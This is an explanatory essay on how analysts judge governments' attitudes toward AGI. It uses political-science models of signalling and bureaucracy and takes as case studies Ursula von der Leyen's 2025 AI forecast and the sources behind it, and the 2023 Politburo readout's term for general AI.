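# How governments' attitudes toward AGI are judged, and why leaders may not speak for their officials

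## What it means for a government to take AGI seriously

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several American and Chinese companies name it as their goal, and governments have had to form a view on whether to fund it, regulate it, race for it or wait. Campaigners want to know whether ministers understand what may be coming, and rival states want to know whether they are in a race. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, pointed out that American talk of an AI race assumes that China is also sprinting toward AGI, and argued that there was little sign of this in Chinese government policy at the time.

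People usually describe a government's attitude toward AGI by saying that it does or does not "take AGI seriously". In a typical example from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has stated publicly that the US government takes the possibility of AGI seriously and is preparing for it. This claim is hard to check because it leaves open what AGI is, what taking it seriously involves, and which of the several million people who work for the US government are doing so. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* (2025), advises anyone curious about China's attitude to first ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

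### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary, and Negele and colleagues collected the main ones. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes most physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies, describes a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks. Google DeepMind prefers to define levels of AGI, based on how general a system is and what percentage of people it outperforms. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure using a standard psychological model of human mental abilities. Negele and colleagues use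 the term for systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work.

People set different thresholds for AGI. Some mean AI that can do AI research better than most human experts, because such a system might speed up its own improvement. Others mean AI that can do all the desk work of science, or all cognitive work in the economy, including work that depends on unwritten know-how. The strictest definitions add physical work. Negele and colleagues think that AI may well cross these thresholds in roughly that order, over a period of years, and that experts could keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived until systems are broadly superhuman. Two ministers could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether AGI is near. This section's opening definition, which covers nearly all intellectual tasks, corresponds to the cognitive-work threshold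 and doesn't require physical work.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in every field. Negele and colleagues found its definitions even sparser and vaguer than those of AGI, though at least two companies have put the word in their names. Since September 2026, President Trump has also used it as his preferred name for AI in general, so an American official who says "superintelligence" may mean ordinary chatbots.

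Similar terms can also be mistaken for AGI. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI models", a category with a much lower bar than AGI, since a model can belong to it without being able to do anyone's job. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Sometimes "AGI" is only a brand name. Qian describes a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar and a Chinese online handbook called "Way to AGI". Only two of the handbook's hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and most of the rest teach people to use AI tools and make money from them. Counting mentions of the term would therefore exaggerate China's interest in AGI.

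### Four claims in one phrase

Even once the definition is settled, "takes AGI seriously" combines four claims: that the government thinks AGI is possible, that it thinks AGI is near, that it wants to build AGI, and that it fears AGI. A government that thinks AGI is near must also think it is possible, but otherwise any of these claims can easily be true without the others.

A ministry can believe that AGI is possible and still see no reason to act on it this decade. The International AI Safety Report, as Negele and colleagues read it, gives reasonable grounds for this view because it stresses gaps in current systems and argues that AGI may need several fundamental changes of approach. Officials who took this view would treat AGI much as most governments have treated fusion power, as a possible but distant technology.

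A government can believe AGI is near without trying to build it. A small country without a frontier AI company, meaning one that makes some of the most capable models of its time, might expect AGI within five years and plan only for its effects on jobs, tax revenue and dependence on foreign suppliers. A government can also expect AGI soon without planning for it at all. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. Negele and colleagues quoted her remark at the start of their report and concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI.

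It is harder to tell whether a government wants to build AGI, because governments say "AI" far more often than "AGI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". A government could want that for exports, jobs and weapons without having any opinion on AGI. The United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. Its state-backed investment vehicle MGX is one of the main funders of Stargate, an American data-centre project. Either of two motives would explain the investment: Negele and colleagues mention reports that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in AGI, and they also explain that the country sees computing power as a way to depend less on oil.

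Fearing AGI requires less belief in it than any other way of taking it seriously. A government can worry about an outcome it thinks unlikely and distant if the outcome is bad enough, which is why some states pay astronomers to look for asteroids. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the character called the Believer argues that Chinese thinkers who voice concern about existential risk must believe in transformative AI, or they would have nothing to be concerned about. Their concern does imply that they think transformative AI is possible, but it doesn't show when they expect it.

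It also matters what officials fear. They may fear that a rival will get AGI first, that terrorists will use it to make weapons, or that a small group with loyal AI systems will seize power. They may also fear mass unemployment, or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Fear of a rival is a reason to hurry, while fear of losing control is a reason to slow down, so reporting only that a government "fears AGI" leaves out the information that would help predict what it does. A single official can have both fears, and both are almost certainly present in a government of thousands of officials.

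ChinaTalk's informal term "AGI-pilled" describes someone convinced that AGI is possible and likely within years. People often stretch the term to also include wanting to build AGI.

### Who the government is

People often speak about a state as if it were one person. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, called this the rational policy model, or Model I, in a well-known critique, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968). Analysts who use the model start from something a nation did, assume that the nation chose it for a purpose, and look for the goal that would make the choice reasonable. They might explain the Soviet missiles in Cuba, for example, as an attempt to probe American resolve or to correct an imbalance in nuclear forces. Allison thought this shorthand was useful but hid as much as it revealed, and he proposed two other models to use alongside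 it.

In Model II, a government's actions are the output of large organisations that follow their own routines. In Model III, they result from bargaining among people who share power but hold different posts and want different things. Allison compares interpreting a government's actions to watching a chess game on a screen without seeing the players. An observer would naturally assume that one person is moving the white pieces to win. After several odd games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance is playing, with separate organisations moving the rooks and the bishops by routine, or that a committee is haggling over each move.

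Model III includes the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. Allison illustrates this with a dispute over the B-36, a long-range American bomber. An admiral testified that the aircraft was a bad gamble with national security, while the Secretary of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. Neither man's position surprised anyone. The saying also applies to differences in rank. A president deals with whatever comes next on a crowded schedule and tries to keep options open. Most problems take shape among lower-ranking officials, whom Allison, in the language of the time, calls "Indians" as opposed to "Chiefs". Their main difficulty is getting a Chief's attention.

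This theory can be used to make rough predictions about AGI. An industry ministry will tend to see a sector to promote, and a labour ministry a threat to jobs. Armed forces will ask how the technology could help with weapons and planning, and intelligence services will ask what rivals can already do. Legislators hear from constituents and companies. Local authorities compete for investment, and will describe a data centre they already wanted in whatever terms the central government currently favours. Personal advisers see the leader more than the others do, and have a reason to raise issues that make the leader look far-sighted. The vertical part of the theory applies particularly well to a technology whose arrival is uncertain and some years off. Junior specialists may worry about AGI for years before a head of government mentions it, or a technology executive may convince a head of government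 over dinner that it matters while ministries carry on as before.

These are guesses based on the office a person holds. Allison himself warned that people bring baggage to their jobs, so two science ministers in a row can hold opposite views of AGI.

Two episodes from the missile crisis show how disconnected a leader can be from the organizations below him. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of a small, "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles, but the Air Force told him that such a strike was not certain to succeed. According to Allison, that answer was not based on careful study. Air Force planners had ruled out a small strike because their files listed the missiles as "mobile", but civilian experts found the following week that moving and reassembling them took six days. Kennedy also ordered the Navy to draw its blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet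 leader more time to think, and early accounts reported that the Navy had obeyed. Allison inferred from where an American destroyer boarded its first ship that the line had probably stayed where the Navy wanted it, in which case even an analyst who knew everything Kennedy said would have been wrong about where the ships were. Allison admits that what happened is not entirely clear.

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) calls Allison's work a landmark but concludes, after a critical analysis of each model, that all three need substantial reformulation. Model III also may not apply equally well everywhere, because presidents appoint and dismiss many of the people they are supposed to be bargaining with, and some leaders dominate their governments far more than others do. How much officials' views count therefore has to be established case by case. Allison's work still offers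 a modest but useful lesson for studying governments' attitudes toward AGI, which is that evidence about one part of a government may not hold for the rest.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even a leader's own views are hard to judge from statements, because leaders can say what they like. Robert Jervis, who spent much of his career studying how states interpret each other, addressed this problem in a 1970 book. According to Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, he distinguished signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which an actor can't fake because doing so would demand too much or because they are too much a part of what the actor is. Later writers call these cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making if it is false, while a costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the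 view in question.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, whereas leaders are punished over a commitment only if they break it.

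CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 and added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs come due over time, as when a government commits to continued verification of AI systems or to accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them later, as with investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. CSET also warned that signals can be noisy, that some are unintended, and that observers may misread them when they lack the context to judge a technology.

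Heavy spending is evidence that a government believes in AGI only if a government without that belief would probably not have spent the money the same way. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate argues that ordinary economic or military concerns would be enough to justify a $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund. The fund is good evidence that Beijing wants its own chips. A single enormous computing cluster, bought at the expense of projects with quicker returns, would be evidence of belief in AGI because it makes little sense otherwise.

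Cheap talk can still be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models bargaining in which threats carry information even though making them has no direct penalty. A threat over an important security matter may lead the other side to break off relations more widely, so a state that cares little about the issue has reason not to make one. Willingness to threaten is therefore some evidence that the state cares. The model concerns threats between states, and a minister's remark about AGI at a technology conference usually carries no such risk, but the same reasoning helps identify which remarks deserve attention. A finance minister who tells an audience of trade unions that most office jobs may disappear takes a political risk that one who says it to software investors does not.

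Most of this theory concerns governments that want to be believed, but a government may not want others to know what it thinks about AGI. If it thought AGI was near and decisive, it might have good reason to say little, to avoid alarming its rivals or its own public. ChinaTalk's Believer makes this argument about a Chinese vice premier's promise not to join unrestrained international competition, dismissing it as an attempt to keep Americans calm. A weakness of this kind of argument is that it is hard to refute. If bold statements are taken as proof of belief and mild ones as proof of concealment, no statement could count against it.

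### How observers read the signs

People who judge a government's attitude toward AGI interpret the evidence in light of what they already believe. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued from psychology and history that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into their existing theories and images, and that those theories largely determine what they notice. Someone who is sure that China is racing for AGI may see a new data centre as part of that race, while someone who is sure it isn't may see only a property deal.

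*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) tests three accounts of how observers inside governments infer an adversary's long-term intentions. The first is that they look at its military capabilities. The second is that they look at actions that require some sacrifice, such as signing arms treaties or withdrawing troops. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis, is that different observers look at different things. Leaders give most weight to vivid information, above all their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, even when the other side sacrificed nothing to convey it. Intelligence services give most weight to the adversary's weapons, which they have spent years learning to count.

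She studied three cases, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports: American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter, American views of the Soviet Union in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Some of these cases should have favoured the rival accounts. German military power grew at an unprecedented rate in the 1930s, so if capabilities drive everyone's judgment, the British case should have shown it. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps in the 1980s that required great sacrifice, so such behaviour should have dominated American judgments in the Reagan case. The evidence still fitted selective attention better than either alternative. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, leaders in practice often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

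Yarhi-Milo also explains why a costly signal can fail to persuade. A hawk who sees an adversary disarm may conclude that the move is a trick or that the adversary is short of money. She argues that some leaders do not revise their beliefs at all, despite good evidence, because the evidence is not vivid or does not fit their theory of how such states behave.

Her work is about armies and territorial ambitions, and she did not extend it to AGI, but the parallel is fairly close. The closest equivalent to counting missiles is counting AI chips, data centres and power stations, which an intelligence service will be good at. A president, meanwhile, may have heard the other side's leader remark on AI over lunch. If the president and the intelligence service disagree about whether a rival "takes AGI seriously", they may simply be using different evidence. The chip count is mostly evidence of what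 the rival could build, while the remark mostly reflects what its leader was willing to say that day.

### Why officials keep doubts and fears to themselves

Private opinion inside a government tends to be more varied than the public record. One reason Allison gives is that government business moves quickly, so an official who is unsure about a recommendation loses to others who are sure. Officials therefore settle on a firm position for or against before a meeting, even when they have doubts. Uncertainty about AGI is enormous, but an official who privately thinks there is a one-in-four chance of it within five years has to argue either as if it were coming or as if it were not.

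Officials also have limited influence and try to use it on arguments they can win. AGI is a poor choice when it sounds like science fiction to half their colleagues, at least until a leader has mentioned it. After that, doubters are the ones who find it prudent to keep quiet.

A Chief who needs several departments to support a policy often has to leave both the policy and the reasons for it vague because, as Allison observes, different people must agree to slightly different things for quite different reasons. When a national AI strategy mentions "the transformative potential of advanced systems", both a believer in AGI and a confirmed sceptic may have agreed to that wording. Departments clear major speeches through a similar process before they are delivered.

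Other motives are easy to imagine but harder to document. Officials may hold classified information, or worry about moving financial markets or giving a rival ideas. Those under strict party discipline have an obvious reason not to contradict the party line. Officials who hope for a later job at an AI company also have a reason to be guarded, though a less obvious one.

So the written record makes a government look more united than it is. Allison thought that documents seldom capture differences of perception among officials, and that what they do preserve tends to obscure as much as it enlightens. He quotes a scholar he calls a master of this kind of analysis, who would discard the documents if forced to choose between them and a few late, partial interviews with the main participants. But Allison thought interviews were difficult evidence too, because each participant knows only a small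 piece of the story and later events quickly colour memories. His remedy was to talk to many participants soon after the event, which outsiders can rarely do.

### Kinds of evidence and their usual errors

Analysts of government attitudes to AGI draw on seven main kinds of evidence, and each tends to mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | Characteristic error |
|---|---|
| Speeches | Listeners take a line that a speechwriter chose for one audience as the speaker's considered forecast. |
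| Official documents | Readers mistake agreed wording for shared belief, or give an author's opinion in an official journal the weight of a text that commits the leadership. |
| Money | Observers credit to AGI spending that chips, industry or defence would have justified anyway. |
| Personnel | A new office or adviser looks like the conviction of a whole government when it may be one minister's interest and leave with that minister. |
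| Research | Papers from state laboratories reveal what scientists care about, and officials may never have read them. |
| Surveys | The officials who answer may be those who already find the subject interesting, a form of response bias. |
| Interviews | Participants generalise from the part of the government that they saw, and remember it in the light of later events. |

The errors go in different directions. Speeches about AGI probably exaggerate belief when the subject is fashionable and understate it when it is embarrassing. Spending is less affected by fashion, but it lags. A government that changed its mind in March may not show it in a budget until the following year. Combining several kinds of evidence therefore helps, but only on one condition, which a small calculation shows.

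### Weighing a speech and a budget

In this example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 governments expect AGI soon and 80 do not. Before we see any evidence about it, a government picked at random has a 20% chance of expecting AGI soon.

Now its leader gives a speech about AGI. Suppose 16 of the 20 governments that expect AGI would give such a speech, and so would 32 of the 80 others, because the topic is in the news. A government that expects AGI is then twice as likely to give one (80% against 40%). Of the 48 governments that give the speech, 16 expect AGI, so the chance that this government expects AGI rises from 20% to 33%.

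Suppose instead that the evidence is a budget decision that is painful and hard to explain on other grounds, and that 8 of the 20 governments that expect AGI would make it, but only 4 of the 80 that don't. A government that expects AGI is then eight times as likely to make the decision (40% against 5%). Of the 12 governments that make it, 8 expect AGI, so learning that a government made this decision raises the chance that it expects AGI from 20% to 67%.

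Statisticians do the same calculation with odds, which can be updated by multiplication. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The speech multiplies the odds by 2, giving 2 to 4, or 33%. The budget decision multiplies them by 8, giving 8 to 4, or 67%. The multiplier is called a likelihood ratio, and it makes precise the idea behind costly signals, that a signal is informative to the extent that governments without the belief would not send it. If 16 of the 80 unbelieving governments had been willing to spend the money for industrial reasons, the ratio would have fallen from 8 to 2, and the budget decision would have been no stronger evidence than the speech, however large the sum.

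With both pieces of evidence, the odds become 16 to 4, and the chance 80%. This multiplication is valid only if, among governments with the same belief, those that gave the speech are no more likely than the rest to make the budget decision. Suppose instead that the "decision" is just a paragraph in a budget document that officials copied from the leader's speech. Every government that gave the speech would then print the paragraph, whatever it believed, so the paragraph adds no evidence and the chance is still 33%. An analyst who counted it as a second source would report 80%. Real cases usually fall in between. If the speech prompted some actual spending, and believing governments that gave the speech are three times as likely to make the budget decision as non-believing ones that gave it, the odds are 6 to 4, or 60%.

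The same calculation works for silence. With the numbers above, 4 of the 20 governments that expect AGI soon and 48 of the 80 others give no speech, so a silent government has about an 8% chance of expecting AGI soon. If governments that expect AGI soon had reason to hide their views, and 12 of the 20 stayed silent, silence would be equally common in both groups and the chance would stay at 20%.

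The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate, and nobody has a reliable one. An analyst who began at 5% would reach about 30% after the budget decision, and one who began at 50% would reach 89%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Their disagreement is less troubling than the one Yarhi-Milo describes, in which some observers do not update at all.

A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. The ratio of 8 in this example was for the claim that a government expects AGI soon. For the same budget, the ratio might be 20 for the claim that the government wants to build AGI, and barely above 1 for the claim that it fears losing control of AGI.

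## Von der Leyen's 2025 forecast and the sources behind it

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), proposes EU laws, enforces many of them and manages the common budget. Unlike a national government, it has no army or intelligence agency, and the 27 member states keep their own ministries and form their own views on AI. EU rules oblige the institutions to give the public access to documents on EU policies "whatever their medium", as Euronews (2025) reported, so an outsider can ask for the sources behind a sentence in a speech by the Commission's President. Outsiders have no similar way to get the Chinese Communist Party's files, and the American freedom-of-information law does not cover the president's closest advisers.

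### How "some expect" became "we expect"

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke of advanced AI as a danger in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. According to ANSA (2023), she cited a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics about the risk of extinction from AI, and called for a global panel of experts modelled on the UN's climate panel.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She did not say who expected this or whether she agreed. Most of the speech was about investment, including a plan to mobilise €200 billion, and about getting European industry to use AI. She said adoption "should be Europe's focus".

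Three months later, at a conference on the EU budget on 20 May, she presented the forecast as her own side's view. According to the text the Commission released, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

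Von der Leyen made the forecast while arguing that the EU's next budget should be less rigid. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. Officials designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, allocating 90% of it in advance and leaving flexibility worth less than 4%. She gave AI as an example of how fast the world can change, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. She mentioned AI only once more, in a list of sectors that a new competitiveness fund would support.

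If von der Leyen had been sure that machines would reason almost like people within 19 months, she might have mentioned the effects on jobs or tax revenue. She concluded only that nobody can tell where innovation will lead, and any large forecasting error would have supported that point. But a budget conference is an odd place to discuss the future of work, so her silence on it is only weak evidence about what she believed.

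### The request for her sources

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request for the data behind the forecast. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer such a request after registering it, but this answer took about three months. L'Indipendente published a detailed account in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

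In its reply, the Commission cited the "professional knowledge" of its services and the scientific literature. It named four people: three chief executives, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Sam Altman of its competitor OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The scientists who later wrote to von der Leyen in protest mentioned only the three chief executives and left out Bengio. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the passage. The omission made the Commission's sourcing look worse than it was, because Bengio does not sell chips or chatbots.

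L'Indipendente's account of the reply mentions no internal study. If the Commission's own experts had estimated when AI would approach human reasoning, citing their estimate would have been the obvious way to answer a hostile request. The omission is fairly good evidence that the speechwriters had no such study. It is weaker evidence about what officials thought, because the rules give access only to documents and an expert may never have written an opinion down.

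It is also unclear when the Commission assembled its list of sources. ICCL found that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the reply, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson responded that staff use AI in their daily work under human oversight. If staff used a chatbot to answer the request, they may have looked for supporting statements after the speech. The four names would then be what the Commission could find to defend itself, and the speechwriter may have read other sources or none.

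### Limits of records requests

Delays like ICCL's are common. In April 2023 someone asked the Commission for documents its trade department had sent or received about the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Commission missed its deadlines and replied in August, after the European Ombudsman had intervened. It identified 14 documents and withheld all or part of four. In the European Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote that EU institutions still needed to handle requests more promptly and consistently.

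Correspondence with companies would be especially useful for studying attitudes to AGI because it could show how executives' opinions reach officials, but it is hard to get. *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a year-long fight to obtain the messages that American technology companies had sent to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology.

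Requests for documents can miss evidence that has already been deleted. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request* concerns a text message that the French president sent von der Leyen in January 2024 about a trade agreement with South American countries. When someone requested the message, the Commission confirmed the exchange but could not find the text, because it had arrived on Signal with disappearing messages switched on. If a technology executive had texted von der Leyen about AI in the same way, ICCL's request would not have recovered the message.

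Officials also decide what to file. The European Commission explained in its *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, issued after a ruling on another request, that its registration rules are meant to make "important documents" accessible. Notes for one line about AI in a budget speech may not qualify. Access may also be narrowing. In September 2025, the environmental law group ClientEarth went to court over rules from December 2024 that, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025), keep the public from seeing documents on ongoing cases.

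### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, as MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists included computer scientists, psychologists and sociologists, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories.

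The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They argued that the three chief executives had been marketing their products, and that von der Leyen had damaged Europe's credibility and fed a speculative bubble by repeating their claims. They also worried that she was making it harder for Commission staff to judge the claims of companies the Commission regulates. They asked her to retract the statement, examine such marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

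The complaint about her sources is stronger than the complaint about accuracy. An executive who is raising billions of dollars has a reason to say that human-level AI is close whether or not it is, so the statement is weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain. It is still slight evidence, because the heads of AI companies see their own models months before outsiders do. The letter wrongly treated commercial interest as if it made the forecast false.

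Some coverage overstated her claim. MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the following year, but she had said "approach". Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her statement as being about AI superintelligence, but she had used neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI".

A Commission spokesperson responded that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports the rest of the answer, which was that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". This was a fair account of why von der Leyen had mentioned AI in a speech about flexible budgets, but it is harder to reconcile with her words, because expecting something to happen next year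 is predicting it. The spokesperson could have defended the sentence by pointing out how little the word "approach" commits anyone to. Instead, the Commission distanced itself from the forecast within six months of the speech by presenting it as one scenario among several.

### What the Commission's services wrote

The Commission had put AGI into an official document six weeks before the budget speech. On 9 April 2025, it adopted the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a strategy addressed to the European Parliament and the member states. Such a strategy isn't law, but it goes through the Commission's departments and commits the institution to a policy, so it is better evidence of an institutional view than a line in a speech.

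According to the plan, the next generation of frontier models should "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The drafters described AGI as able to handle highly complex and diverse tasks and to match human capabilities. They gave no date for reaching AGI, and "towards" does not specify how close the next models would come.

This passage introduces the case for AI Gigafactories, which are data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. The largest of the EU's existing AI supercomputers had up to 25,000. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for as many as five Gigafactories. The drafters mention AGI again when they discuss finance, saying that moving the frontier forward, "including towards" AGI, would require helping companies to grow. In both places they give AGI as a reason to invest. They also justify the Gigafactories by competitiveness,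 scientific strength and secure supply chains, and the Commission could have wanted them for those reasons even if it had not considered AGI.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, see the plan as proof that executives' speculation had entered EU policy. Kris Shrishak works for ICCL and signed the letter. Negele and colleagues cite both the speech and the plan as signs that senior Europeans had begun to take short timelines seriously. But the plan's drafters credited its vision to von der Leyen's Paris speech, which included the words "some expect", so an analyst who counts the plan and the speeches separately is partly counting the same office twice.

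The Commission's next big AI document, the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), dated 8 October, used more ordinary language. Its opening described AI as advancing at an "unprecedented pace" and likely to reshape industries and the public sector, and listed technologies including AI agents, digital twins (computer models of physical objects) and small specialised models. That opening is consistent with expecting nothing more than very useful software.

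The Commission's specialists have mostly published on measurement. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, co-authored a paper in *Science* on proportionality in evaluating AI risks. The Commission also lists a JRC paper on nine problems with AI benchmarks and a collection of outside reports on how to assess models' capabilities and risks. People who write about flaws in benchmarks are well placed to check a claim about human reasoning, but their papers on testing models don't show when they expect AGI. Even a JRC paper that predicted a date for AGI would not settle the Commission's view. A JRC report by Purificato, Bili and colleagues (2025), for example, carries the standard disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

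### Whether the forecast came true

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026, and AI had approached human reasoning by that December. The evidence was more mixed when the scientists wrote their letter. Negele and colleagues, whose research ended the month the letter was written, described models that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business or notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

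Doubts persisted in June 2026, when more than 150 mathematicians signed a declaration warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's ability to solve hard mathematical problems, as Futurism reported. But solving problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is much harder for an AI system than approaching human reasoning. By the middle of the year, Anthropic's Mythos model could search huge amounts of code without human help and combine previously unknown security flaws, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. By the end of the year, leading models could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

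AGI would require AI to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and whether it does is still debatable. Von der Leyen's forecast required less, and AI reached that level on time, so the signatories were wrong to call the forecast inaccurate.

### Whether the Commission believed it

Von der Leyen's correct forecast does not show that anyone at the Commission can forecast AI progress. She could make the statement without committing herself to anything, and the disclosed material contains no sign that her officials had examined it beforehand.

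If the Commission as a whole had expected human-level reasoning within months, it would probably have started to plan for it. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources up to November 2025 and found that Europe had limited strategic awareness of progress in frontier AI. Their main recommendation, made in December 2025, was that the Commission President order a report on preparing for AGI, similar to the one former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi wrote for her on competitiveness. An assessment of this kind should have come before her forecast in May.

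The Commission did more in 2026, mainly in response to Mythos. After the model's capabilities became public, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the Commission had enough experts to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July the office added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

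Hiring is better evidence of the Commission's priorities than a speech, because it costs money. But the AI Act needed enforcers regardless of what officials in Brussels thought about AGI. A security scare would also explain the extra staff, even if no one believed AGI was near.

In 2026, von der Leyen emphasised access to AI models. American authorities had forced Anthropic to block its latest models over national security concerns, and on 17 June she told leaders of the G7 countries and technology companies that Europeans and Americans had a mutual interest in being able to "safely use the best AI models", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Her remarks, like the Gigafactories, fit a Commission that worried about depending on other countries' technology, which it could do without expecting AGI by any particular date.

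## The 2023 Politburo statement and the Chinese term for AGI

People outside the Chinese Communist Party cannot request the files behind its leaders' statements, so they study the wording of what the Party publishes. On AGI, much of the argument is about one sentence from April 2023 and how to translate a term in it, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*).

### A sentence in an economic readout

The Politburo consists of 24 senior officials from the Party, the state and the armed forces. It meets in private under Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. The state news agency Xinhua often publishes an official summary, called a readout. Readouts attribute conclusions to "the meeting", so a reader can't tell who raised a subject or whether anyone objected.

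On 28 April 2023 the Politburo met to discuss the economy. CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), an English account from the state broadcaster, covers growth, housing, foreign investment and jobs for graduates. It has one sentence on AI, after electric cars, charging piles and the power grid and before fiscal policy. The Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, create good conditions for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The Chinese verb for "attach importance to", *zhongshi*, can also mean "take seriously", so if *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant AGI, the Politburo had told officials almost literally to take AGI seriously.

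Outsiders noticed the sentence because the term was new at this level. Heide wrote in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the development of such systems. Jiang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*, in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, that AGI had appeared in a Politburo statement for the first time. But the State Council, China's cabinet, had already used the term in its 2017 plan for AI. According to Chan (2026) in *Does China care about AGI?*, it appears there once, in a line about mathematical models and theories.

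AI was one item on a long economic agenda at the April 2023 meeting. Chan also calls the meeting a study session on AI, which makes the sentence seem like stronger evidence than it is. At a study session, an outside expert leads the Politburo in discussing one chosen topic, as CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) explains. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI there.

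### Two readings of the term

Heide lists three English translations of the Chinese term that people use, depending on context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The choice matters because general-purpose AI already existed in April 2023. ChatGPT, for example, could draft a letter, translate it and correct a computer program, whereas a face-recognition system could only recognise faces. If the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, it was telling officials to pay attention to chatbots and the models behind them.

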